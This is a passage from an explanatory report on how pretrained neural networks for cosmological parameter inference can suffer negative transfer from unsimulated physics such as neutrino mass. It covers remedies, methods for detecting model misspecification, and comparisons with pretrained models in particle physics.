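Resetting replaces some of a network's learned weights with random ones. *Reset It and Forget It* (2023) found that repeatedly resetting the last layer improved later transfer. The paper also describes earlier research that used resetting as a compromise between fine-tuning a pretrained network and training one from scratch.

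A team could apply this selectively by resetting the weights of the σ8 output and keeping those for Ωm, h and ns. That would erase the final step from features to σ8, but it would help only if the hidden layers still carried enough large-scale information. If those layers had already mixed small and large scales in a way that suits ΛCDM, the problem would remain.

Each input to the JCAP networks corresponds to a known scale, so a team could do a more precise reset, changing only the first-layer weights attached to small scales. Unlike the small-scale removal that ScienceBlog reported, this would keep the data and erase only what the network had learned to do with them. But small scales also help to measure other parameters, so the reset would lose some of the benefit of pretraining. It would also send new random signals into the later layers, much as new random outputs disturb the earlier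 ones.

### Penalizing features that transfer badly

Chen and colleagues tried to suppress harmful features without identifying them in advance. Their method, batch spectral shrinkage, collects the features of a batch of examples in a matrix and breaks it into independent patterns. Each pattern has a singular value, σ, which measures its strength in the batch and has nothing to do with σ8. The method then adds a penalty to the training error:

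penalty = η × (sum of σ² over the k weakest patterns),

where η sets the strength of the penalty. Chen and colleagues chose to penalize weak patterns because these faded by themselves when a network had plenty of data for fine-tuning. They took this as a sign that the patterns didn't transfer.

The gains were largest with small training sets. In a test on identifying car models, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 40.6% when the researchers used 15% of the training images, but only from 87.2% to 87.6% when they used all of them. The method required negligible extra computing. It did less well when Jiang, Chan and colleagues later tested it on language models in *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025). Its average accuracy over five tasks was 38.9%, compared with 39.1% for ordinary fine-tuning.

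It could easily backfire for neutrinos. In the simple model, subtracting the large-scale signal from the small-scale one gives

(s − m) − (s + noise) = −(m + noise).

This difference is the only combination that cancels out s, so it is the one that reveals neutrino mass. If s varies much more than m, the difference is also the weaker pattern in the data. For example, with a variance of 16 for s, 4 for m and 1 for the noise, the two patterns have variances of about 35 and 2.4, and the weaker one is close to this difference. A penalty on weak patterns could therefore suppress the feature that the network needs, and it would not suppress the misleading cue for σ8, because that cue is strong.

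Chen and colleagues also found that penalizing weights for moving away from their pretrained values led to a higher error rate than ordinary weight decay, especially with few examples. Small learning rates also keep weights close to those values, and in the JCAP study the maximum learning rate for fine-tuning was a hundredth of the maximum for pretraining. A higher limit might let the network correct its cue for σ8 sooner, but it could also worsen the estimates of the other parameters.

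*Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (2023) instead targets rare features and features with a misleading correlation to the right answer. Its method improved on earlier fine-tuning methods by up to 4.76% across eleven datasets. Once neutrinos have mass, small-scale power resembles a feature with a misleading correlation, but the method compares examples in the same category, so it would need changes to estimate a continuous quantity such as Mν.

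### Forgetting on purpose

Jiang and colleagues tested deliberate unlearning as a remedy for negative transfer, which makes their study the closest test of the slogan. They fine-tuned a language model with about a billion weights on one subject while making it forget others. The model first generated its own answers in the subjects to be forgotten. The researchers then scored how strongly each answer conflicted with the new task, and selected the ones with the most conflict. For every seven examples that the model learned, it unlearned one of these answers, using the combined error

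L = (sum of errors on seven examples to learn) − β × (error on one example to forget).

The minus sign rewards the model for getting the unwanted example wrong, and the small number β limits that reward. When the researchers drew the examples to forget from all the other subjects, accuracy improved on all five tasks, by 1.5% to 7.9% of its original value.

The order of forgetting and learning mattered a great deal. When the model did all its forgetting before learning the new task, accuracy usually fell, in one case by 74% of its original value. Jiang and colleagues think that forgetting first damaged basic knowledge the model needed later. This version of unlearning best matches ScienceBlog's headline, but it worked badly, at least in language models.

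Even the better version had drawbacks. Scoring the examples took about as much computing as one extra pass through the data to be forgotten. In about half of the combinations, the model lost nearly all its ability in the subject it had been made to forget. That loss may be acceptable when a language model forgets arithmetic to learn psychology, but a cosmology network has no separate subject to give up. It learns both the unhelpful cue for σ8 and the useful cues for Ωm, h and ns from the same ΛCDM simulations.

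A team could try to make the network unlearn only its σ8 output by rewarding errors on it in ΛCDM simulations. But this wouldn't necessarily remove the cue behind that output. The network could instead learn to reverse the cue, always predicting a low σ8 when small-scale power is high, and the team would then have a new bias to correct.

### Including the new physics in pretraining

Another approach is to prevent the unhelpful cue from forming by including massive neutrinos in some of the pretraining universes. The network then learns from the start that small-scale power has two causes, and the output for Mν is trained during pretraining instead of being a dummy node.

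In the simple model, suppose a share q of the pretraining universes have neutrinos. The best weight on the small-scale signal is then

w = 1 / (1 + 4q).

The table shows where fine-tuning would begin.

| Share with neutrinos | Weight on the small-scale signal | MSE in neutrino universes before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.89 |
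| 100% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In this model, even a 10% share of relevant examples removes about half of the initial error. The real benefit could be larger or smaller, but including a modest share should help more than trying to erase the cue afterward.

Yamamoto and Bayer offer some indirect support. They pretrained networks on quick, approximate simulations that contained only gravity, then fine-tuned them on more detailed ones. Pretraining reduced the number of detailed simulations needed by about 90% when these also contained only gravity, and by about 80% when they included gas and the network used the power spectrum of all the matter. Pretraining helped more when the physics of the two stages was more similar. Yamamoto and Bayer suggest pretraining on quick models that add approximate effects of gas, but did not test this.

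Gas flows driven by exploding stars and black holes can weaken small-scale clustering, much as a lower σ8 does. Yamamoto and Bayer expected that this degeneracy might cause negative transfer but found none, which also complicates the case for a remedy. Their test was less demanding than the neutrino one, because the networks estimated only Ωm and σ8, not the strength of the gas effects. The score also combined both parameters, so a gain on Ωm could have hidden a small loss on σ8.

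Mixed pretraining requires simulations of the new physics, which transfer learning is supposed to reduce the need for. It still makes sense if quick, approximate simulations are accurate enough for pretraining, or if several projects can share the same mixed set. But it protects only against effects that someone has thought to include.

### When the data are the limit

No training method can separate two parameters if the data don't. Suppose that two sets of parameter values, θ₁ and θ₂, produce every possible spectrum x with the same probability. Bayes' rule then gives

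p(θ₁ | x) / p(θ₂ | x) = p(θ₁) / p(θ₂).

The spectrum doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so observing it can't change which set is more likely. Real degeneracies are rarely this exact, but they still limit how small the error can get.

With the ordinary power spectrum, the networks were already close to the estimated error floor for Mν, so unlearning ΛCDM would have barely improved their estimates. The same is probably true of fR0. A team in that position needs different data, and the counts of dark matter clumps and voids that Bayer and colleagues studied are a good place to start, especially since existing simulations can supply them.

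Better training could help with the marked power spectrum, which contained more information about Mν than the networks used. In the simple model, correcting a network that is halfway through its adjustment lowers the MSE from 1.6 to 0.8. Also cutting the variance of the large-scale noise to a quarter would lower it to 0.24. But if the network kept its halfway weight of 0.6 on the small-scale signal, the better data alone would lower the MSE only from 1.6 to about 1.5. More informative observables offer the larger gain in the long run, but a pretrained network can't use them until it stops relying on its old cue.

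## How could an analysis notice physics that no one simulated?

An analysis can detect unsimulated physics only if the real data show a pattern that its simulations can't reproduce with any choice of parameters. Physicists can look for such a mismatch by checking how closely the data resemble the simulations, training a classifier with a "none of these" category, or using a network to search for differences between the data and a reference sample. These methods are all less sensitive than a search for one known effect, and they can't detect an effect that looks exactly like a change in a ΛCDM parameter.

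### Misspecification

A model is misspecified when the process that produced the data is not among those the model can describe. Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, a review of the problem in physics, write this as

P* ∉ {P_θ : θ ∈ Θ},

where P* is the real process, P_θ is the model with parameter values θ, and Θ contains all the values that the model allows. The JCAP study avoided this situation, because its test universes came from the same sets of simulations as the universes used for training or fine-tuning.

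In the simple model of negative transfer, the small-scale signal is s − m and the large-scale signal is s + noise. A network trained only on universes without neutrino mass returns s − 2 in a universe with m = 2, and if it also estimates its own uncertainty, the estimate is zero. That estimate is based on the network's errors in training, so it can't account for a difference between the training universes and the real one.

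Good results on simulated test data don't rule this out. *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest to estimate two ΛCDM parameters from simulated maps of gravitational lensing. The leading entries' error ranges were meant to contain the true value 68% of the time, and they did so in about 65% to 72% of cases. But the same code produced the training and test maps, so the contest showed only that the error ranges were reliable within that simulation.

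A mismatch with real data can come from missing physics, but also from coarse simulations, a wrong assumption about noise or a poorly understood telescope. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues give examples of a real discovery and a false one. In 1998, two teams that wanted to measure how quickly cosmic expansion was slowing down found that it was speeding up. In 2014, the BICEP2 team announced that it had detected gravitational waves from the early universe, but the signal turned out to come from dust in our own galaxy.

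### Conventional analyses and the neutrino mass limit

Analyses without neural networks share part of the problem, because they too measure only the parameters someone has put into the model. For example, *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) uses cosmic distances measured by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a large survey of galaxies and quasars. It combines them with data from the cosmic microwave background (CMB) and, in some cases, supernovae (exploding stars) to calculate an upper limit on the total neutrino mass under two assumptions about dark energy.

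| Data | Dark energy | Upper limit on Mν (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| DESI and CMB | Constant | 0.059 electronvolts |
| DESI, CMB and supernovae | Constant | 0.065 electronvolts |
| DESI and CMB | Evolving | 0.166 electronvolts |
| DESI, CMB and supernovae | Evolving | 0.128 electronvolts |

For the evolving case, they describe dark energy by the ratio of its pressure to its energy density,

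w(a) = w₀ + w_a (1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and w_a = 0.

With DESI and CMB data alone, the upper limit on the total neutrino mass is 2.8 times higher if dark energy can evolve than under ΛCDM, which assumes a cosmological constant. Neutrinos add to the matter density once they have slowed down. Under ΛCDM, DESI already favors slightly less matter than the CMB does, so heavier neutrinos make the disagreement worse and the fit favors a mass close to zero. Evolving dark energy can also reconcile the two data sets, which allows heavier neutrinos. An analyst using these observations would therefore exclude a total mass of 0.1 electronvolts if they assumed a cosmological constant, but not if they allowed dark energy to evolve.

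The limit under ΛCDM is almost equal to the minimum of 0.059 electronvolts that oscillation experiments allow, and most of the fit's probability lies at masses below that minimum. This suggests either a chance fluctuation or a fault in the model or the data. The limit also changes under other assumptions. *Neutrino mass constraints in interacting dark energy models after DESI DR2* (2026) finds limits from 0.051 to 0.129 electronvolts in theories where dark energy and dark matter exchange energy, depending on the form of the exchange. The data are much less restrictive without the CMB. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) gives a limit of 1.06 electronvolts for evolving dark energy, using DESI's distances and galaxy clustering with some outside information about ordinary matter and the early ripples.

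One advantage of a conventional analysis is that its likelihood measures how well the best-fitting model describes the data. The usual measure is χ², the sum of squared differences between data and model in units of their expected scatter. A network that returns only parameter values gives no warning when the model fits poorly, so the analyst has to add a separate check.

### Comparing real data with the training simulations

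One such check is to learn how common each kind of data is among the simulations, then see whether the real data fall in a sparsely populated region. Akhmetzhanova, Cuesta-Lazaro and Mishra-Sharma (2025), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Cosmology with Scale-Dependent Normalizing Flows*, do this in two steps. They train a network to compress each map of matter or gas into 40 numbers that are useful for estimating parameters. They then train a normalizing flow, a network that learns a probability density, on those numbers. The density of a summary t is

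p(t) = ∫ p(t | θ) p(θ) dθ,

which is the probability of t averaged over all the parameter values in the simulations. A low value means that the map is unusual whatever its parameters. The researchers repeat the calculation with the maps blurred by different amounts, which shows the scales at which a mismatch begins.

The researchers tested the method on three sets of simulations, Astrid, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, that model exploding stars and black holes differently. They trained the networks on 13,500 Astrid maps and used the other two sets to stand in for the real universe. If a set matched Astrid, its maps would on average fall at the 50th percentile of Astrid's densities. For maps of all matter, SIMBA's average dropped from above 50 on large scales to about 20 on small ones, while IllustrisTNG's stayed near 45. For gas, both fell below 20.

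An average percentile of 20 is strong evidence only when there are many maps. A single map at the 20th percentile is unremarkable, because a fifth of Astrid's own maps rank that low. The test used 27 simulated boxes from each set, and the average over that many would vary by chance by no more than about 8 points. Cosmologists can observe only one universe, but they can divide a large survey into separate regions and treat those much like the boxes.

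The size of the mismatch is also a poor guide to how unreliable the parameter estimates will be. In the gas maps, Akhmetzhanova and colleagues found that IllustrisTNG looked more like Astrid than SIMBA did, yet the network's estimates were less reliable for IllustrisTNG than for SIMBA.

This kind of problem has already affected an analysis of real galaxies. SimBIG, a project that builds simulated galaxy surveys from Quijote runs, trained networks on 20,000 of these surveys and applied them to the BOSS survey. Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* that networks that did equally well on simulated data disagreed substantially about the parameters of the real universe. Such disagreement is a sign that the real data differ from the simulations used for training.

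Pierre and colleagues removed the parts of the summary that differed between simulation methods, then adjusted the observed values to fall within the simulated range. The networks then agreed, with σ8 at 0.80 ± 0.02. This repair is sensible if the simulations place galaxies incorrectly, but it could also erase a real departure from ΛCDM. They also point out that an observation inside the simulated range can't by itself reveal misspecification, because a wrong model can still produce ordinary-looking data.

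### Checking whether scales and probes agree

An analyst can also estimate the same parameter from separate parts of the data. In the simple model, the small-scale estimate of s minus the large-scale estimate is −(m + noise). With a noise variance of 1, a neutrino effect of m = 2 makes the two estimates differ by about two standard deviations. The analyst needs no neutrino simulations to notice this, only the expectation that both scales give the same answer.

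DESI and the CMB provide this kind of test for the real universe. Adame and colleagues find that the two disagree by 2.2 standard deviations under ΛCDM, down from 2.4 before they added new measurements from the absorption of quasar light by hydrogen. To see whether evolving dark energy explains the data better, they compare the lowest χ² of each model. For DESI and the CMB, it falls by 9.8. If dark energy were really constant, two unnecessary parameters would improve the fit by at least that much with probability

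exp(−9.8/2) ≈ 0.7%,

which corresponds to 2.7 standard deviations. Adding supernovae raises this to 3.2, or between 3.0 and 3.5 depending on the supernova collection.

This is interesting evidence for evolving dark energy, but not yet a discovery. Particle physicists usually require five standard deviations, and Cruz-Martinez and colleagues list the pentaquark, a particle reported in 2003 at 4.6 standard deviations that other experiments then failed to find. The new quasar measurements also weaken the case slightly, because they agree well with the ΛCDM prediction from the CMB but differ by about two standard deviations from the prediction of the evolving model that best fits the other data.

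### Classifiers that can answer "none of these"

A classifier sorts data into categories instead of estimating a parameter. An ordinary classifier is limited to the theories in its training set, so it would assign even a completely unfamiliar universe to one of them. In *Seeking New Physics in Cosmology with Bayesian Neural Networks*, Mancarella, Kennedy and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this by adding a "random" category for other departures from ΛCDM to their four named theories: ΛCDM, f(R) gravity, evolving dark energy, and another altered-gravity theory called DGP.

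Their network is Bayesian, which means that each weight is a range of values with probabilities instead of a single number. The program draws a set of weights, calculates a probability for each category, and repeats this many times with new draws. The average for category i is

μ_i = (1/N) Σ p_i(weights),

where N is the number of draws. If the draws disagree, the researchers lower their confidence in the classification, and if no category is probable enough, they leave the spectrum unclassified. The network can therefore answer "none of these" either by choosing the random category or by choosing nothing.

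The researchers calculated power spectra at four cosmic times, with noise like that expected from the Euclid space telescope, and the network classified about 95% of them correctly. They then changed the growth index γ, which controls how fast matter clumps together and is about 0.55 in ΛCDM. The network detected a departure from ΛCDM with at least 95% probability when γ was below about 0.52 or above about 0.59. This comes closer to testing whether an analysis can notice new physics than anything in the JCAP study, because the training set had no examples of this effect.

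It also detected f(R) gravity at an fR0 with a magnitude of about 10⁻⁷, whereas the JCAP networks learned almost nothing about values thousands of times larger. The main reason is probably that Mancarella and colleagues used data from several cosmic times and scales down to k = 2.5, compared with one time and k = 0.5 in the JCAP study. They also left out massive neutrinos, which can hide the effect of altered gravity.

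Success with γ doesn't guarantee success with other effects, because the random category covers only the kinds of departure that the researchers thought to generate. A network may still label an unfamiliar spectrum ΛCDM with high confidence. If the network's mistakes were spread evenly over the categories, about 5% of ΛCDM universes would receive another label, so a single "not ΛCDM" result would be weak evidence.

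Ordinary effects missing from the training set can cause false alarms too. *Classifying Modified Gravity and Dark Energy Theories with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Thummel, Bose and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds massive neutrinos and the effects of gas to the training data for an improved network. It also compares spectra from three standard programs for calculating how matter clusters. A network that learns the small errors of one program can misclassify another program's output as new physics, so the training allows for theoretical error.

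### Comparing data with a reference sample

Particle physicists have developed a method that doesn't require anyone to name the new physics. D'Agnolo and Wulzer (2018), in *Learning New Physics from a Machine*, compare the real data with a reference sample, a large set of events that follow the known theory. A network learns a function f(x), which is the logarithm of how much more common events of type x are in the data than in the reference. If the known theory is right, f should be close to zero everywhere. The test statistic is

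t = −2 min_f [ (N_exp / N_ref) Σ_ref (e^f(x) − 1) − Σ_data f(x) ],

where N_exp is the number of events that the known theory predicts for the data, N_ref is the size of the reference sample, and the two sums run over the reference events and the data. Training adjusts f to make the expression in brackets as small as possible, so t is large when some f describes the data much better than the known theory does.

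This is a likelihood-ratio test in which the network provides the alternative theory. To judge how unusual a value of t is, the physicists generate many artificial data sets without new physics, train a network on each, and count how often t is at least as large. The shape of f also shows where the data differ from expectations.

Suppose the known theory predicts 100 events in some region and the experiment records 130. If f can take only one constant value in that region and is zero elsewhere, the best choice is ln(130/100), and

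t = 2 × (130 ln 1.3 − 30) ≈ 8.2.

A value this large would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. A function with ten adjustable numbers could fit the same excess, but it would also fit random variation, which typically adds about 9 to t. With that many adjustable numbers, a total of 17.2 would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the same 30 extra events would no longer stand out.

The method depends on an accurate reference. *Learning New Physics from an Imperfect Machine* (2021) tested artificial data that contained no new physics but had slightly different experimental conditions from the reference. The network's part of the statistic became large, as if the data contained new physics. A second term, which measures how well a change in those conditions explains the data, canceled the excess and restored the expected distribution of t.

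Cosmology makes both parts of this harder. A collider produces a huge number of independent events, but regions of one universe share the same large-scale ripples and are observed with the same telescope. The reference is also less certain because it depends on the values of the ΛCDM parameters. An analyst would have to treat these parameters like the uncertain experimental conditions, and the correction would then absorb any new effect that a change in σ8 could explain.

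### Why a general search is less sensitive

For two fully specified theories, no other test with the same false-positive rate detects the alternative more often than a likelihood-ratio test. This result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, applies only if the physicist knows what to look for. A general search has to check for many possible patterns, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm, so the detection threshold has to rise to compensate.

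The table shows the loss of sensitivity in a simple case, where the measurements are independent, the noise is Gaussian, and the threshold allows 5% false positives. The second column shows how often the test would miss an effect with a combined strength of two standard deviations. The last column gives the strength at which the test detects an effect half the time.

| What the analyst knows | Missed at strength 2 | Strength needed to catch half |
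|---|---|---|
| The pattern and its direction | 36% | 1.6 |
| The pattern but not its direction | 48% | 2.0 |
| Only that it affects some of 10 numbers | 79% | 3.0 |
| Only that it affects some of 79 numbers | 91% | 4.7 |

With as many numbers as the JCAP networks received, an analyst who didn't know the pattern would need an effect almost three times as strong as one who knew it would need. Compressing the data first, as Akhmetzhanova and colleagues do, reduces the strength needed. But they train the compression to keep information about known parameters, so it may discard the feature that would have revealed new physics.

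Mancarella and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in their classifiers. A specialist network that only had to distinguish ΛCDM from f(R) gravity detected an fR0 of about 10⁻⁸, roughly a tenth of the value the five-category network needed. A sensible strategy is to combine a general search for unexpected effects with specialist networks for the most plausible theories.

The general search still needs a fair test in cosmology, which the second phase of the lensing contest should provide. In Dai and colleagues' design, some test maps follow different physical assumptions, and entrants receive no examples or description of them. The score is the average share of unusual maps that a method catches at false-positive rates from 0.1% to 5%. Random guessing would score about 0.013 and a perfect method 1. Submissions were open until October 2026, but the November paper has results only for the first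 phase.

### Effects that imitate a familiar parameter

All these methods fail if the new effect is completely degenerate with a known parameter. Every universe with the effect then has a ΛCDM counterpart that produces the same data with the same probability. If that counterpart lies within the range of the simulations, the density check finds nothing unusual, the data give the classifier no basis for rejecting ΛCDM, and a reference search that lets the parameters vary can fit the effect by adjusting them. In the simple model, this would happen if neutrino mass lowered the large-scale signal by m as well, because both scales would then give the same wrong value of s.

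Cruz-Martinez and colleagues suggest testing an analysis in advance on artificial data from several theories, to find out how large a departure it would absorb without showing a problem. This can reveal blind spots only for effects that someone can simulate.

Even when a mismatch is visible, several explanations may fit it. The tension between DESI and the CMB could come from evolving dark energy, from an exchange of energy between dark energy and dark matter, or from CMB light scattering more on its way to Earth than cosmologists think. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) explores the extra scattering as a way to keep ΛCDM with a realistic neutrino mass. Adame and colleagues tested this idea by leaving out the CMB measurements that most directly limit the scattering. DESI and the CMB then agreed, but the amount of scattering conflicted with the omitted measurements,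 and the matter density with supernovae.

More scattering would also imply that matter clumps more strongly, which Euclid can test with gravitational lensing. Euclid has not yet produced a result on neutrino mass or evolving dark energy from its main survey. Aussel (2026), in *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*, says that the November 2026 release contains images, spectra and catalogs covering around a billion objects, and that the lensing measurements and other products needed for cosmology will follow in June 2027. The cosmology blogger telescoper (2026), in *Euclid DR1-Foundation*, expects no official cosmology results from this data set before mid-2027.

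## Do other pretrained physics models show the same benefit and harm?

Pretraining has helped with many other physics problems, and clear harm is less common. In several cosmology tests, networks pretrained on quick simulations needed 5 to 20 times fewer slow simulations. But in particle physics, some pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch, even though the physics had barely changed. Another model predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly but failed to learn the force behind them. These results depend partly on how similar the two tasks are and partly on what the network could ignore during pretraining.

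### From gravity alone to gravity and gas

*Transfer learning for multifidelity simulation-based inference in cosmology* (Saoulis, Piras and colleagues, 2025) used CAMELS, a collection of small simulated universes with sides of 25 Mpc/h. Some runs follow only gravity, while hydrodynamical runs also include gas, stars and black holes. According to Yamamoto and Bayer, a hydrodynamical run takes about 3,000 processor hours and a gravity-only run about 250.

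The researchers cut each box into 15 slices and made a map of the dark matter in each. Their network compresses a map into 128 numbers and turns those into a probability distribution over the parameters. They trained it first on gravity-only maps, then on hydrodynamical maps with a learning rate 20 times lower. They trained the baseline on hydrodynamical maps alone.

In the first test, the network estimated Ωm and σ8 while four background settings for exploding stars and black holes varied. After fine-tuning on only 200 maps, the pretrained network assigned a higher probability to the true values than the baseline did after 6,400, but its error ranges were too narrow. They became reliable at about 800 maps, while the baseline needed 6,400, eight times as many. In a harder test, with five cosmological parameters and 23 background settings, pretraining reduced the number of maps needed by a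 factor of 10 to 15.

Each simulation supplies 15 maps, so 800 maps correspond to about 53 simulations and 6,400 to about 427. Pretraining in the first test used roughly 800 gravity-only simulations. With the processor hours above, the totals are

baseline: 427 × 3,000 ≈ 1.28 million hours

pretrained: 53 × 3,000 + 800 × 250 ≈ 0.36 million hours.

A team that had to run everything itself would therefore reduce its computing by a factor of about 3.5 instead of eight.

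Saoulis and colleagues also reported the errors on Ωm and σ8 separately, and pretraining greatly reduced both. The pretrained network did slightly worse than one trained from scratch only when they fine-tuned on all the hydrodynamical maps, and raising the learning rate removed the gap. In the JCAP study, by contrast, the harm was worst with the fewest simulations.

The harder test included a degeneracy, because σ8 and ns have similar effects on the small scales that these maps cover. Pretraining still brought large gains. Both parameters varied across the gravity-only universes, so the network had already learned that either could produce these effects. In the JCAP study, by contrast, pretraining did not include neutrino mass.

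### Training on both kinds of simulation at once

In *Simulation-Efficient Cosmological Inference with Multi-Fidelity SBI* (simulation-based inference), Thiele, Bayer and Takeishi (2025) kept using the quick simulations during the second stage of training. Their test closely resembles the JCAP study, with the same five parameters, power-spectrum summary and large set of Quijote runs, but here those runs are the slow, accurate simulations. The quick ones come from FastPM, a simpler gravity program that needs 10 to 100 times less computing per run.

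The method minimizes a sum of three errors,

L = L₁ + αL₂ + βL₃,

where α and β set the weight of the second and third.

- L₁ is the usual error in estimating parameters from the accurate simulations.
- L₂ involves a second network, which converts the features of a quick simulation into those expected from an accurate one. It penalizes poor parameter estimates from the converted features, and poor conversions in cases where both versions of a universe exist.
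- L₃ penalizes disagreement with a network trained only on the quick simulations.

Thiele and colleagues used 10,000 quick simulations and 100, 300 or 1,000 accurate ones. Their method beat ordinary pretraining on all three of their measures, most clearly with the fewest accurate simulations. They call the improvement moderate and don't say how many fewer accurate simulations the method needs. In their example with 100 accurate simulations, ordinary pretraining gave nearly the same result as the new method, while the network without quick simulations was far from the reference. Most of the benefit therefore came from adding the quick simulations rather than from the new method.

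The method would be hard to apply to new physics. A quick ΛCDM run can substitute for an accurate one because the two can share all their parameter values. No ΛCDM run can match all the parameters of a run with a neutrino mass of 0.5 electronvolts, and converting the ΛCDM run's features would not show how that mass changes the spectrum. L₃ could even prolong negative transfer, because it would keep pulling the σ8 estimate toward that of a network trained without neutrinos.

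Other groups have started from much cruder simulations. *Field-level weak lensing cosmology with 60 simulations using multifidelity simulation-based inference* (2026) begins with random maps with a log-normal density distribution, then moves to maps from full gravity simulations.

### Why new physics is harder than better simulations

In the simple model of negative transfer, a fixed simulation error is easier to correct than the effect of massive neutrinos. Suppose a quick simulation makes the small-scale signal 10% too weak, so that it equals 0.9s instead of s. A network pretrained on it will overestimate s by 11% in accurate simulations. Fine-tuning can fix this with a few examples because it only has to correct one number. With massive neutrinos, the signal is s − m, and m differs from one universe to the next, so no fixed correction works.

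Gas is an intermediate case, because its effect also varies from one simulation to the next but the network doesn't have to estimate it. The table adds the savings in computing to the results of Yamamoto and Bayer described earlier. Their 2,000 quick pretraining runs together took less computing than a single hydrodynamical run.

| Target | Reduction in slow simulations | Reduction in total computing |
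|---|---|---|
| Matter in gravity-only runs | About 90% | 8.8 times |
| Dark matter in runs with gas | 85% | 6.8 times |
| All matter in runs with gas | About 80% | 4.7 times |

Larger pretraining sets increased the savings, and the best networks needed only 5% to 15% as many slow simulations as the baseline.

The small size of the CAMELS boxes may help to explain why gas did no visible harm. In the simple model, let v be the variance of the new effect divided by the variance of the large-scale noise. A pretrained network starts with all its weight on small scales and an error of v, in units of the noise variance. The lowest possible error is v/(1 + v), so

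starting error / lowest error = 1 + v.

In the neutrino example, v was 4, and the pretrained network started with five times the minimum error. If the noise were 40 times larger, v would be 0.1 and the network would start only 10% above that minimum. A CAMELS box has 1/64,000 of the volume of a Quijote box and contains no waves longer than 25 Mpc/h. A network trained on such boxes has little large-scale information to use, with or without pretraining, so relying on small scales adds little to its error. In a large survey, the same confusion between gas and σ8 could matter more.

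### From collider jets to neutrino events

Particle physicists have pretrained much larger models. Many of these work with jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. OmniLearned learned to classify and generate jets from a collection of about a billion. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) pretrained ParticleViT on the same collection, but only to classify jets. Its labels covered 200 types of jet and ten more categories for the dataset a jet came from.

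In *Cross-Domain Transfer with Particle Physics Foundation Models*, Krzmanc, Mikuni and colleagues (2026) moved both models from collider jets to simulated data from MINERvA, a Fermilab experiment that studied how neutrinos strike atomic nuclei. A MINERvA event typically has one to ten detected objects, while a collider jet has around 100 particles and hundreds of times the energy. The models had to estimate the energy released in each event and recognize events that produced particles called pions.

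Pretraining helped mostly by shortening the training. With the same amount of computing, the pretrained models had lower errors than identical models that started from random weights. By the end of training, pretraining had improved pion recognition only marginally. It made OmniLearned's energy estimates more precise in events where the neutrino transferred little momentum, but ParticleViT's were about as accurate as without pretraining.

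These results don't show how much less data a pretrained model needs, because every model trained on the same six million events. Pretraining also saved little computing in absolute terms. Training one of these models took about 1.5 to 8 hours on a single graphics processor, whereas the cosmologists saved hundreds of thousands of processor hours on simulations.

Krzmanc and colleagues also tried BERT, a language model pretrained on text. It gave at most a slight head start in recognizing pions and none in estimating energy, so pretraining on particles seems to matter more than pretraining in general. But pretraining on very different data can still help. Krzmanc and colleagues mention an earlier study in which weights from a language model gave a clearer benefit on cosmological maps. In *OmniCosmos*, Mikuni, Elsharkawy and Nachman (2025) found that a model pretrained on collider data improved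 estimates of cosmological parameters and galaxy velocities, even though jets and galaxies have almost no physics in common. Both kinds of data consist of points in space with properties attached, and a model may reuse what it has learned about such patterns.

### Harm without new physics

Elsharkawy, Birk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science*, found harm when they changed the task and left the physics much the same. They pretrained versions of OmniLearned on 100 million simulated jets with three objectives, alone and in every combination:

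- classification, where the model identifies the type of jet;
- generation, where it learns to turn random noise into realistic jets;
- masking, where it fills in the 40% of particles that the researchers have hidden.

They then fine-tuned each model for two new tasks: distinguishing jets made by top quarks from ordinary jets, and generating jets from a different dataset.

For recognizing top quarks, pretraining on classification worked best when the researchers used all 1.2 million labeled jets. With only 10,000 jets, pretraining on both classification and masking worked best at every model size. Pretraining on generation alone never helped, and some of these models did worse than models trained from scratch.

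The pattern reversed when the models generated jets. The table shows the error in one measure of jet shape, which reflects how clearly a jet splits into two streams, for models with about 7 million and 51 million weights.

| Pretraining objective | 7 million weights | 51 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Generation | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| All three | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Masking | 3.0 | 7.9 |
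| Classification | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| Classification and masking | 4.8 | 9.4 |

Pretraining on classification made the smaller model's error 80% larger than it was with no pretraining, a difference well outside the stated uncertainties. For the larger model, the uncertainties are too wide to be sure of harm. The stated uncertainties reflect only the random choice of jets for the comparison, so results could vary more between training runs.

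The harm occurred even with 550,000 jets for fine-tuning, so it wasn't simply due to a lack of examples. Limited training time may have contributed. Elsharkawy and colleagues stopped every generation run after 70,000 updates, and the models pretrained without generation were still improving late in training.

A likely reason for the mismatch is that the two tasks need different information. A model that classifies jets needs only the features that differ between types, while one that generates jets must also reproduce the features the types share. Elsharkawy and colleagues suggested a similar explanation but did not test it.

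More pretraining didn't always help either. The larger model's ability to recognize top quarks peaked well before pretraining ended. When the smallest model was fine-tuned on 10,000 labeled jets, increasing its pretraining set from 100,000 to 100 million jets brought almost no benefit on average.

The study doesn't give a simple figure for the data saved. It reports a data-efficiency score,

score = (performance with n jets / from-scratch performance with 1.2 million) × (1.2 million / n).

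At 10,000 jets the second factor is 120. A model could perform at a tenth of the reference level and still score 12, so the score does not measure savings. The clearest saving was in training time for generation, where models pretrained on that task often matched the from-scratch model's final result after a fifth as many passes through the data.

### Models of fluid flow

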